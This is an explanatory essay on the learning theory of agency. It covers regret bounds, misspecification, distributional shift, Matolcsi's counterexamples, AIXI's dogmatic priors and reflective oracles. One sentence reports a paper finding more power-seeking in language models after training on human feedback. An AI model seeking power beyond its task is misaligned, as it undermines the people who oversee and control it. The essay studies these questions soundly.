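# Why an online reinforcement learner can fail to be an effective agent under distributional shift and non-realizability

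## When an online learner counts as an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Many systems do this only during a training phase, but an online learner keeps updating from its own experience for as long as it acts. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, holds that an online learner can "easily fail at agentic-ness", even though it resembles an agent in having a goal (the reward), starting without knowledge of its surroundings, and adjusting to them. Whether it fails depends on how well its learning algorithm handles distributional shift, where new data differ from the data it learned from, and non-realizability, where the true environment is not among those the algorithm treats as possible.

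Kosoy makes the remark in a single sentence near the end of a review of Alex Turner's post *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* (2023), and does not argue for it there. Any support has to come from learning theory, which requires a more exact definition of an agent and of what counts as failing to be one.

### The dispute over a word

Turner was thinking of large neural networks like GPT-4. Once training ends, the network's parameters stop changing, and the network and a procedure for sampling from its outputs together define a fixed mapping from observations to probability distributions over outputs. Turner wants to call this mapping only a "policy". Whether it plans, has a goal, or represents its own situation is an open question about its internal workings. He compares calling it an agent before anyone has examined those workings to a detective calling one of the suspects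 "criminal".

He grants that some policies would count as agents. A network that searched a few moves ahead to increase the number of diamonds it predicted would be doing something agentic, but someone would first have to discover that it does this. The common use of "agent" for policies isn't evidence either way, because researchers already used the word like that in 1995, long before anyone could study what deep networks learn from reward.

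Turner looks for better evidence that reinforcement learning produces agents and finds some, mostly weak. The method works on robots and video games, which seem to require self-directed action. It can strengthen behaviour that no human could demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Many of its algorithms are "on-policy", meaning that the policy's present behaviour affects its future training data. He calls none of these strong evidence. He spends slightly longer on an experimental paper he had only skimmed, which reported more power-seeking in language models after training on human feedback, and on signs that animal brains do something similar to reinforcement learning. On balance, he leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning combines existing abilities to pursue goals, but he does not think this follows from the name of the method.

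Readers objected in the LessWrong comments. One raised AlphaZero, which plays board games by running a tree search between seeing the board and choosing a move. Its "policy network" is only one part of that search, so the reader thought it odd to call the whole system a policy. Another replied that in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, a policy may be a lookup table or may involve extensive computation such as search. A third reserved "agent" for the larger system made up of the policy being trained, the learning method, the exploration tricks and any associated modelling and planning.

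That last usage is close to Kosoy's own. Kosoy thinks Turner has a valid point but takes it too far. Turner's argument concerns the system that remains after learning ends, and he sets online learning aside in a parenthesis, for simplicity. The learning algorithm, including its training procedure, is much more plausibly an agent than that remaining system.

### Two definitions, three candidates

Turner's post does not discuss in detail what an agent is, so Kosoy's review gives two informal definitions. Under the algorithmic definition, an agent learns models of its environment, uses them to generate plans towards a goal, and executes the plans. Such a system is called a "model-and-plan agent" below. Under the other definition, which Kosoy calls "axiomatic", an agent is a system that effectively pursues a goal in an unknown environment, so it must perform well in a large variety of environments.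 This definition concerns only behaviour, and a system that meets it is called an "effective agent" below.

Suppose engineers train a network to steer a robot around one warehouse and then freeze its weights. The frozen policy may contain a model of the warehouse, and may even plan with it, but it learns no new models, so it does not meet the first clause of the algorithmic definition. It does worse on the behavioural definition, because it may be useless in another building even if it is excellent in the warehouse, and nothing in its design would correct that.

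A policy with frozen parameters can still adapt if its actions depend on a long enough stretch of recent observations, as when a language model picks up a pattern from the text in its context. According to Kosoy, whether a policy on its own is a model-and-plan agent depends on whether it can do this kind of in-context reinforcement learning, which is "far from obvious". Under the behavioural definition, the answer depends on the range of environments the policy can adapt to. A robot policy that can work out the floor plan of any warehouse within its first few minutes is an effective agent for warehouses, but perhaps not for any other environment.

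The online learning algorithm as a whole has the strongest claim to being an agent. If it is model-based, it builds an explicit model of its environment, and its current policy is a plan that it carries out by running the policy. If it is model-free, it directly learns which actions lead to high reward. It may still learn a model implicitly, though Kosoy finds this less clear. It would also "arguably adapt" to whatever environment it met, as the behavioural definition requires.

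An online learner can meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other, and Kosoy's remark about failure depends on this difference. A learner that learns models, plans with them and executes the plans is a model-and-plan agent, but it is not an effective one if every one of its models is wrong in a way that matters. A learner with no explicit model still satisfies the behavioural definition if it gets nearly the maximum possible reward in whatever environment it encounters. Kosoy's remark is best read as describing a failure to be effective, which is also the kind of failure that can be analysed mathematically.

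### The formal setting

In round $t$, the learner takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$. The history $h_t = a_1o_1\ldots a_to_t$ is the sequence of actions and observations through round $t$. A policy $\pi$ maps each history to the next action, or to a distribution over actions. An environment $\mu$ maps a history and the latest action to a distribution over the next observation. The learner also receives a reward between 0 and 1 each round, which depends on the action and the observation.

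Since a policy in this sense may use the whole history, a complete online learning algorithm is a single policy that determines how to act after any possible history. Turner's frozen network is also a policy, often one that ignores most of the history. The formalism does not distinguish between the two, so the difference has to show up in how much reward they earn.

Write $V_T(\pi,\mu)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over $T$ rounds in environment $\mu$. The regret of $\pi$ is

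$$R_T(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} V_T(\pi',\mu) - V_T(\pi,\mu),$$

the reward that the best policy for this environment would have earned, minus what the learner earned. Regret is the price of not knowing at the start which environment one is in. It is sublinear if $R_T/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, so that the average loss per round disappears. (Some of the theory gives later rewards less weight by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, and lets $\gamma$ approach 1 where the definitions here let $T$ grow.)

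A two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, shows what this amounts to. Let the left arm pay 1 with probability 0.6 and the right arm pay 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise let them pay nothing. The best policy always pulls left and expects $0.6T$. Compare three learners that do not have these numbers:

- The coin-tosser picks an arm at random every time. It loses 0.05 per round on average.
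- The hasty learner tries each arm once and then stays for good with the arm that paid, tossing a coin if there was a tie. It ends up on the wrong arm 45% of the time: 20% because only the right arm paid, and 25% through ties.
- The tester keeps trying both arms on a thinning schedule, so that after the first few hundred rounds each arm has had at least $10\sqrt{t}$ pulls by round $t$. In all other rounds it pulls the arm with the better average so far.

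| Rounds | Best policy earns | Coin-tosser's regret | Hasty learner's regret | Tester's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 500 | about 450 | about 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 50,000 | about 45,000 | about 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 60,000,000 | 5,000,000 | about 4,500,000 | about 10,000 |

Only the tester has sublinear regret. Its total loss never stops growing, but its loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001.

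A frozen policy that always pulls left would beat all three here, with zero regret. If someone swapped the arms before the first round, its regret would grow by 0.1 every round, while the tester would do as well as before. Performance in a single environment therefore can't show that a system is an effective agent. The system has to be judged across a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, the set of environments that the learner treats as possible. A class is learnable if a single learner has sublinear regret in every environment in the class. Two-armed bandits form a learnable class because the tester pulls both arms infinitely often, so both averages converge to their true values, while the fraction of rounds it spends testing goes to zero.

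Another standard is Bayesian. Each environment $\mu$ in the class has a prior weight $\zeta(\mu)$, and the weights add up to 1. A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward under those weights. If the class is learnable and has countably many members, all with positive weight, then the Bayes-optimal policy for horizon $T$ also has regret per round that goes to zero in every environment as $T$ grows. Because the class is learnable, some learner's regret per round goes to zero in every environment, and so does its weighted average over the class. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest weighted average of any policy, so its average goes to zero too. Regret is never negative, so the policy's regret per round in any one environment is at most this average divided by $\zeta(\mu)$, which also goes to zero.

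The last step divides by the weight of the true environment, so the argument does not apply if that environment is outside the class and therefore has no weight.

### What a regret bound captures

The behavioural definition is much older than Kosoy's review. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) summarised dozens of informal definitions of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They quantified this as a policy's average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on those that a short program can describe. This measure is useful in theory, but *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

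A regret bound over a class of environments applies the same idea without the averaging. The goal is to earn reward, and the class provides the variety of environments. Because the learner doesn't know which environment it is in, the same policy is used for all of them. The policy performs well if, in each environment, it earns nearly as much reward as a policy built for that environment.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives several reasons to require a guarantee for each environment separately, even though an average is easier to work with. A system that does well on average over an ensemble of possible universes need not do well in ours, which is the only one we observe. A guarantee for each environment also provides a definition of learning, in which a system has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Finally, evolution selected people for gathering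 berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that some guarantee of broad competence underlies intelligence, though it is only a hint because it comes from a single species.

The bound is more interesting when it covers a broader class of environments. The tester is an effective agent for slot machines, but nobody would call it an agent without that qualifier. Theorists have proved learnability for far richer classes, including worlds with finitely many hidden states in which the learner can always get from any state to any other. No algorithm can learn the class of all computable environments, because some of them contain traps, which are actions whose bad consequences cannot be undone.

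A learner with sublinear regret can also be too slow to be useful. In Kosoy's example, a terminal requires a password of $n$ binary digits. The learner types one digit at a time, finds out only after the last whether the whole string was right, and starts again if it was not. This environment has a short description, and the way back to the start is never long, but these two properties cannot guarantee a small regret bound, because no method is better than trying the passwords one after another. With 40 digits and one keystroke a second, the average search takes about 700,000 years, after which the learner's regret per round falls towards zero.

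A regret bound by itself also does not limit how much computation the learner may use. Kosoy starts from Hutter's AIXI, an ideal learner that is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments but that no computer can run. Efficient algorithms exist for some narrower priors, such as those over environments with few states. According to Kosoy, these priors exclude irreversible actions, mostly have no preference for simple explanations, and are too limited to describe the real world.

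In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) write that their field has standard mathematical models of an environment but no standard model of an agent. They add that the field tends to treat learning as a search for a solution, after which the learner can stop. They prefer to treat learning as continual adaptation, and they leave open whether regret is still the right measure when there is no solution to converge on. The definition above can be applied to a changing world because its benchmark is the best policy for the whole course of events, including the changes. But that benchmark may be so demanding that no learner comes near it, because the policy is chosen with every change known in advance.

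### Realizability and three sources of shift

An environment is realizable for a learner if it belongs to the learner's hypothesis class. Otherwise it is non-realizable, and the learner is misspecified.

Kosoy argues that realistic learners are normally misspecified. To act nearly optimally under its prior, a learner must be able to find a good policy for each hypothesis within its computing budget, which usually requires being able to simulate the hypothesis. But the real world can be too complex for the learner to simulate, because it contains the learner's own hardware and other systems at least as complicated. Even AIXI can be misspecified, since its hypotheses are all computable and a world containing a second AIXI is not. Learning without realizability has a rich theory for classification and sequence prediction, but Kosoy describes the non-realizable case as much less understood for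 reinforcement learning.

Distributional shift differs from misspecification, though the two often occur together. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classifies the changes a learner may face by their scope and by their driver. The driver, or what causes the change, matters most here.

Sometimes the world changes by itself. Suppose the two arms swap payouts after round 10,000, when the tester has pulled left 9,000 times and right 1,000 times. Its averages are now based on obsolete data, and if the pulls come out as expected, they cross only at round 25,600. For more than 15,000 rounds the tester prefers the wrong arm, even though it keeps updating, and it loses about 1,500 units of reward, compared with 100 before the swap. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement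 learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) interprets "stop learning" as settling permanently on one fixed base behaviour. The tester never stops learning in that sense, so continuing to learn is evidently not enough to ensure that an agent adapts in time.

In the formal setting, an environment may depend on the whole history, so "left is better until round 10,000, then right" is a single fixed environment, though not an ordinary bandit. The swap is therefore a case of misspecification for a learner whose hypotheses are all static, but not for one whose hypothesis class includes environments that change in this way.

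The learner's own behaviour can also cause shift. A robot that has just learned to open doors starts to see rooms that are missing from all its earlier data, even though the building hasn't changed. Turner counted this on-policy loop as weak evidence for agency, but it can do harm as easily as good. The hasty learner never pulls the other arm again, so it never gets the data that would correct it. This kind of shift doesn't require misspecification. The true environment can be in the class from the start, and the learner may still not have gathered the observations needed to identify it.

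Other actors may also respond to what the learner does. A competitor may cut its prices after the learner's pricing program does, or an opponent in a game may figure out the learner's habits. In these cases, shift and misspecification are hard to separate. If two learners, Alice and Bob, each had a hypothesis that exactly simulated the other, Alice would have to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and so on forever. Kosoy notes that, for this reason, each party is rarely a realizable environment for the other.

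### Faults of the algorithm and limits on every algorithm

Doing badly in some environment isn't enough to show that a learner is defective. The tester's trouble after the swap looks like a defect that a better design could reduce, for instance by giving recent pulls more weight, but the 700,000 years at the password terminal don't look like that kind of defect.

One can make the difference exact. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of environments in which the learner may really find itself, given everything that its designers could have built into it. This need not be the same as its hypothesis class. The quantity

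$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}} R_T(\pi,\mu)$$

is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve over that set. A learner whose own worst case is no higher has met a limit on every algorithm. Whatever it loses beyond that is the fault of its algorithm. If computing time is short, the minimum should run only over policies that can be computed in the time available.

In a simple guessing game, part of a learner's loss can be unavoidable and part can be the learner's own fault. In each round the learner and an opponent show heads or tails, and the learner earns 1 if the two match. Let $\mathcal{M}$ contain every possible opponent. For any learner, there is then an opponent that always shows the side the learner is less likely to choose. Against that opponent the learner wins at most half of the $T$ rounds on average, while a policy built for that opponent would win them all.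 Every learner therefore has an expected regret of at least $T/2$ against some opponent, and a learner that tosses a fair coin never has more. Any learner that follows a deterministic rule can lose every round to an opponent that predicts its choices. Its regret is then $T$, half of which it could have avoided by tossing a coin.

Kosoy sorts the difficulties of learning theory along similar lines. On this view, traps and password games are problems with the guarantees theorists usually state, which no agent can meet, rather than defects of the agent. Non-realizability, however, might be a problem with how the agent itself is defined.

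Where the line falls depends on $\mathcal{M}$, and so on what one thinks the learner could have been given in advance. Suppose the designers of the password learner knew the first 30 digits. That would leave 1,024 candidates, which a sensible program would try in less than half a day. If the learner they built still started from scratch, the 700,000 years it needs would be a fault.

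## Why low regret inside the hypothesis class need not carry over

A regret bound over a hypothesis class limits how much a learner loses in environments that belong to the class. David Matolcsi built several counterexamples to the idea that a broad enough class also makes the learner competent in environments just outside it. He did so while assessing infra-Bayesianism, an approach that uses partial models and whose current guarantees he considers fairly weak.

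### A trigger that no hypothesis predicts

His simplest example has two actions, X and Y, and two observations, 0 and 1. X gives a reward of 1 and Y a reward of 0, whatever the observation. The learner is given this reward function from the start, so any sensible program would play X in every round. Every hypothesis in the class is a bandit, meaning that the chance of observing a 1 depends only on the latest action.

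Now take a learner that plays Y for as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and that switches to X for good after the first departure from this pattern. If the observations come from a fair coin, the pattern survives $t$ rounds with probability $2^{-t}$. The expected number of bad rounds is therefore

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}2^{-t}=2.$$

Regret is at most slightly higher in other bandits. If Y produces a 1 with probability $p$, the expected number of bad rounds is $(2-p)/(1-p+p^2)$, which peaks at about 2.15 when $p$ is about 0.27. So this learner's regret stays below 2.2 in every environment in its class, however long it plays. That is a much stronger guarantee than the tester had in the two-armed bandit, though this problem is easier.

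If the observations actually alternate, the same learner plays Y forever, because its rule never switches actions in response to the new observation it receives each round. Its regret after $T$ rounds is $T$, the worst possible.

Matolcsi also gives a looser rule that doesn't require one exact sequence. The learner plays Y after $n$ rounds if the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most $\sqrt n$ and at most $\sqrt n$ observations repeat the one before. This allows 100 repeats in 10,000 rounds, so a few slips in the alternation would not save the learner from playing Y. Under a bandit, however, a learner that sticks to one action sees a repeat at least half the time on average, so the condition soon fails.

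Widening the class can remove this trigger, but the learner can still have a different one. An environment with two hidden states can produce the alternating sequence, and it belongs to the learnable class of finite-state environments in which the learner can always reach any state from any other. A learner with sublinear regret throughout that class can't go on playing Y in the alternating world. Matolcsi's next sequence has a 1 in every round whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1) and a 0 in every other round. It begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.

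The output of a deterministic finite-state environment eventually repeats in a cycle, but the square-free sequence never does. Every hypothesis in the wider class therefore assigns the continuation of this sequence a probability that shrinks towards zero as it gets longer. A learner that plays Y along the sequence still has sublinear regret under all of these hypotheses.

A regret bound weights the learner's behaviour after each history by the probability of that history under the hypotheses. It therefore barely constrains behaviour after a history that is nearly impossible under all of them, even if that history is common in the true environment. The square-free sequence could be such a history, because a very short program generates it and some real process might too. If the trigger were a random string of a thousand bits, it would hardly matter, because the real world would almost never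 produce it either.

### What Bayes-optimality adds

For a learnable class, Bayes-optimality is a stricter standard than sublinear regret, and it rules out some of the foolish behaviour above. An environment is oblivious if the learner's actions don't affect the observations. If every environment in the class is oblivious, and at least one with positive prior weight gives every finite sequence of observations nonzero probability, as a fair coin does, then a Bayes-optimal learner never plays a dominated action, meaning one that earns less reward than a particular alternative whatever the observation is.

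The proof takes a policy that plays Y after some history and changes only that move to X. The observations stay the same because they don't depend on actions, and the reward in that round goes up. Since the history has positive probability under the prior, the policy's overall expected reward also goes up, so the original policy was not Bayes-optimal.

This argument does not require the true environment to be in the class. A learner that meets both conditions plays X in the alternating world and in the square-free world, even if its hypotheses include neither. The condition about the coin is necessary because Bayes-optimality does not constrain behaviour after a history with zero prior probability. Matolcsi does not find the result very impressive. Finding a Bayes-optimal policy is also usually computationally intractable, whereas several well-known algorithms achieve low regret.

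The result also fails once the class contains hypotheses in which actions influence observations. In Matolcsi's example, put in terms of penalty points, playing Y adds 1 point and observing a 1 adds 10, while playing X and observing a 0 add none. The true environment is oblivious, so the learner should always play X, but the learner doesn't know this. It gives some prior weight to hypotheses in which Y makes 0s more likely, and under those hypotheses playing Y could lower the total penalty.

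The learner experiments and finds no connection between its actions and the observations. But before it settles on X, the observations start to spell out a message in Morse code. According to the message, the learner's actions haven't mattered so far, but if it plays Y until round 1,000, it will get 1,000 rounds of 0s. The learner complies, but the 0s don't come. The next message contains an apology for the lie and the same offer for round 10,000.

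Whether the learner keeps falling for this depends on its prior. Suppose that for every $n$ the prior gives fairly high weight to a hypothesis in which such messages appear until round $10^n$ and compliance then brings $10^n$ rounds of 0s. Suppose also that Morse code is very improbable under all other hypotheses. A few repetitions of the message then raise the probability of the matching hypothesis to at least one half. When the promised 0s do not arrive, the learner drops that hypothesis, but the one that matches the next message has not been ruled out.

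With a discount factor $\gamma$, one can calculate how long the deception lasts. In round $t$, complying costs 1 immediately and offers a saving of 10 about $9t$ rounds later, with probability one half. The learner complies while $5\gamma^{9t}>1$, which for $\gamma$ close to 1 means until about

$$t=\frac{\ln 5}{9(1-\gamma)}\approx\frac{0.18}{1-\gamma}.$$

The learner's effective lifetime is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, and it wastes roughly the first 18% of them. For $\gamma=0.9999$, this is about 1,800 of 10,000 rounds. Raising $\gamma$ lengthens both the lifetime and the period in which the learner is misled by the same proportion, so its average loss doesn't go to zero.

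None of these hypotheses contains a trap, because in each one an action's consequences last only a limited time. The class can therefore be learnable, and the learner can be Bayes-optimal for it, with positive weight on every member. The learner fails because the class does not include an environment that repeatedly leads it to expect outcomes that do not occur.

### Whether the examples are too contrived to matter

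Matolcsi finds the 0101 learner contrived, because it is hard to see why anyone would end up with an algorithm that has this defect. The Morse example needs a prior that strongly favours messages being true, though a prior could just as well include hypotheses in which doing the opposite brings the reward. A theory of which algorithms training tends to select might one day rule out both examples.

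This objection is reasonable against the claim that online learners usually fail in this way, since the examples provide no evidence that they do. But the examples do show that low regret inside a class does not imply good behaviour outside it. Proving good behaviour outside the class requires some further property of the algorithm.

Misspecification can also hurt a learner with ordinary hypotheses and an ordinary prior. Suppose a learner gets a reward of 1 each time it correctly guesses the next flip of a coin. Its hypotheses are coins with a fixed bias, and its prior treats all biases as equally likely. The Bayes-optimal policy is to guess the side that has come up more often. Suppose the flips actually arrive in blocks that double in length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each block, that block's side accounts for about two thirds of all flips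 so far, so the learner keeps guessing it for about the first third of the next block, when every flip lands on the other side. The learner is therefore wrong about a third of the time in every block, while a rule that repeats the last flip is wrong only once per block.

One could defend the learner by saying that its class was far too narrow. The pattern in the doubling blocks is easy to see, and a short program can generate it. The same is true of the alternating and square-free sequences. The natural response is to put every computable pattern into the class at once instead of widening it step by step.

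### A universal class for prediction

Ray Solomonoff proposed such a class for sequence prediction in the 1960s. Imagine feeding random bits as a program to a universal computer. The Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the shortest inputs $p$ that make the output start with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple patterns get more of it. To predict the next bit, one conditions $M$ on the bits so far.

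If some computable distribution $\mu$ generates the sequence, then $M(x)$ is always at least a fixed fraction of $\mu(x)$, and Solomonoff proved that the predictions of $M$ converge to those of $\mu$ with probability 1. This result covers the alternating, square-free and doubling sequences. But it assumes that the whole data source is computable, which is another form of realizability. The interesting case is a world that is only partly regular.

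In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied a sequence in which every even bit copies the odd bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary and possibly uncomputable. A child would soon learn to predict the even bits, but for six years experts had been unable to determine whether Solomonoff's predictor would. The question matters for ordinary classification, where a simple rule may determine an image's label even though no computable rule determines which images appear.

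Their answer depends on whether the predictor is normalised. Some programs stop or loop without printing anything more, so the probabilities that $M$ gives to a next 0 and a next 1 add up to less than 1. Solomonoff's normalised version rescales them to add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor learns every computable sub-pattern. If a computable rule sometimes predicts the next bit, sometimes abstains, and is never wrong, then the normalised predictor's probability for the correct bit converges to 1 on the bits that the rule predicts.

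The proof compares programs that predict a wrong bit with programs that stop. Because the rule is computable, one can detect the first place where a program's output breaks it and stop the program there. The programs that predict a wrong bit therefore have about as much weight as programs that stop. Along any infinite sequence, the weight of programs that stop becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs that match the sequence so far, so the wrong bit's share of the prediction goes to zero.

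For the unnormalised $M$, they found sequences that obey the copying rule but on which $M$'s probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. Their theorem about the normalised version implies that the missing probability goes to the sequence ending, not to the wrong bit, so a learner that only compares 0 with 1 would still eventually choose correctly. They left open what happens when the regularity is itself random, for instance when each even bit is 0 with probability 0.8. Matolcsi conjectures that Solomonoff's predictor learns this too, but thinks a proof would be hard.

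So a universal class helps in sequence prediction even outside the class, although specialists worked for years to show that an idealised predictor can learn to copy a bit. These results apply to a passive observer, which sees the next bit regardless of what it predicted.

### Universal priors that lock AIXI into bad behaviour

Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's idea to a learner that acts. Its hypotheses are programs that take the learner's actions as input and produce its observations and rewards. AIXI gives simpler programs more weight, updates the weights on the history, and in each round takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward.

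The weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. This choice has only a limited effect on prediction, because switching to another universal language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice can be disastrous for a learner that acts. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains a version of one of their constructions, the "dogmatic prior".

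For any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, and any environment $\nu$, we can define a second environment $\rho_\nu$ that is identical to $\nu$ while the learner follows $\pi$ but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The prior can give $\rho_\nu$ much more weight than $\nu$ and still be universal, because every environment keeps some weight. As long as AIXI follows $\pi$, the two environments produce the same observations, so their relative weight never changes. Only a deviation would distinguish them, and AIXI expects almost no reward after deviating.

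The two-armed bandit from the previous section shows how large the loss can be. Let $\pi$ always pull the right arm, which gives an average reward of 0.5, while the left arm would give 0.6. Suppose the prior puts 99% of the weight of each pair on the ruinous version. AIXI then expects at most 0.01 per round from pulling left, since the best outcome gives a reward of 1 and has a probability of at most 1%. As long as AIXI expects more than that from the right arm, it never tries the left one, and its regret grows by 0.1 every round. According to the thesis, AIXI deviates from $\pi$ only when it expects very little from obeying it, because then it has little to lose.

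In this example, the true environment is in the class and has positive weight, so misspecification doesn't explain the failure. The earlier argument that Bayes-optimal learners have sublinear regret applies only to learnable classes, and traps make this class unlearnable. Making AIXI's class universal avoids misspecification, but the class then includes imaginary traps that the learner can never rule out without risking a real one.

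Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal under any universal prior, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. However, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class of environments. If a rival policy ever acts differently from yours, some computable environment gives a higher reward for your action at that point than for the rival's. Such an environment needs only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality rules out no policy in much smaller classes either.

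A dogmatic prior is at least as artificial as Matolcsi's Morse prior, but nobody has a formal definition of a sensible programming language that would exclude it. The usual appeal to universality can't exclude it either. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises the same difficulty for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. No theorem usefully limits how much that measure depends on the choice of universal machine, as one does for program length.

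It is unclear whether AIXI would settle on X in the Morse world. Matolcsi points out that its prior would first have to be restricted to environments without traps, and even then he is unsure. The selected-bits theorem suggests that AIXI would settle on X, but a possible large reward in the distant future might affect a learner that acts more than one that only predicts.

### Why a feasible class omits the truth

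A learner that a computer can run must use a smaller hypothesis class than AIXI's. It can't treat every conceivable environment as equally possible, because then its past observations would support no prediction over any other. It has to start with a limited set of hypotheses, and its designers know too little about the world to ensure that any hypothesis in the set describes it exactly.

Limits on computing time narrow the set further. One could keep Solomonoff's prior but limit how long its programs run, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior". According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, this usually gives a learner that is computable in principle but still takes far too long. Recent research links the difficulty of finding short, fast programs for given data to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie modern cryptography. If such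 functions exist, parts of the world may follow a simple rule that no feasible learner can recover from the data.

A learner can sometimes discover that a hypothesis is true without being able to simulate it. Suppose there are only two hypotheses about how someone labels networks of points. Under one, the label is the smallest number of colours needed to give every pair of linked points different colours. Under the other, it is that number plus one. Computing this number for a large network can be infeasible, but seeing the label of a single-point network is enough to identify the right hypothesis. The learner would still be unable to predict the next label for a large network. Examples like this are also rare, and it is very unlikely that a class which people could write down and a machine could learn would include an exact description of the universe.

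Self-reference would remain a problem even with unlimited computing time. An opponent in the earlier guessing game could run a copy of the learner's prediction algorithm and choose whichever move it assigns a lower probability, so no prediction algorithm can be right about such an opponent.

Making the hypotheses more powerful doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes how it comes back at every level. No program can compute the optimal predictor's probabilities for Solomonoff's class to a guaranteed accuracy. The hypotheses can be given an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. But if its answers are deterministic, the best predictor for those hypotheses needs more than the oracle provides. The learner is then always more powerful than its hypotheses, so a second learner of the same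 kind remains outside the class, as a second AIXI did.

### Two players who model each other

Game theorists met this problem in repeated games. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that two players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each plays Bayes-optimally and assigns positive prior probability to the other's actual strategy. In such an equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a little by changing strategy alone. The condition on the priors, called the "grain of truth", is realizability when the environment is another learner. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein restate Kalai and Lehrer's result in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016).

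In any single round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, perhaps forever, and will defect for good after that round or once either player defects. The best reply is to cooperate until the other's defection seems too close, then defect for good. This reply is one of the strategies each player thinks the other might use, so both players can hold true beliefs about each other.

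Adding tit-for-tat to the class can break this arrangement. Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move, so it forgives a defection once the opponent cooperates again. A player may then do better by defecting once and returning to cooperation, to see whether the other player forgives, but no strategy in the class does that. A player who reasons correctly about the enlarged class may therefore choose a strategy outside it, and the opponent's beliefs then no longer include the strategy the player is actually using.

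*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) states the general problem in terms of regret. Alice and Bob play a known game, and each assumes that the other's strategy lies in a class $H$. A strategy with low regret against everything in $H$ may itself lie outside $H$. In that case, if Alice's strategy is in $H$, Bob's must be outside it, so at least one of them faces a non-realizable environment. The grain of truth problem is to find a large and natural class that contains strategies with low regret against all its members.

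### Reflective oracles and their price

Leike and colleagues solve the problem, in one sense, by letting every player consult a "reflective oracle", which answers whether a given randomised program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold. The program may itself consult the same oracle, which seems to invite a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and outputs 1 exactly when the answer is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, because the program would then never output 1, and wrong if it always answered no, because the program would then always output 1.

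A reflective oracle avoids this problem because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. Here it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability one half, which is exactly the threshold at which random answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that an oracle exists that answers all such questions consistently. If a program might never halt, the oracle also divides the missing probability between 0 and 1, so that every program yields a complete distribution.

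With such an oracle, a player can compute a Bayes-optimal reply to a mixture of programs that use the oracle. That reply is itself a program that uses the oracle, so the class of such programs includes the players that learn about it. Leike and colleagues' class includes all computable policies and the Bayes-optimal policies for a wide range of priors over the class.

This gives the players a grain of truth but doesn't make them effective agents. When the players also have to learn the rules of the game, Bayes-optimal players may fail to act optimally even in the long run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes in its account of the work that such players generally don't converge to a Nash equilibrium. Players that use Thompson sampling do converge to an approximate one. They draw one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs, follow its best policy for a while, and then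 draw again. A Bayes-optimal player tries an action only if it expects the trial to increase its total reward. A player using Thompson sampling sometimes acts on hypotheses that are probably false, and so collects data it would otherwise miss.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that there are many reflective oracles and all the players must use the same one. In effect, somebody has to coordinate the designs of all the agents in advance, which a company releasing a trading program can't arrange with its competitors. Computation is another obstacle. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answers. But nobody can tell whether it has settled, and the approximation doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

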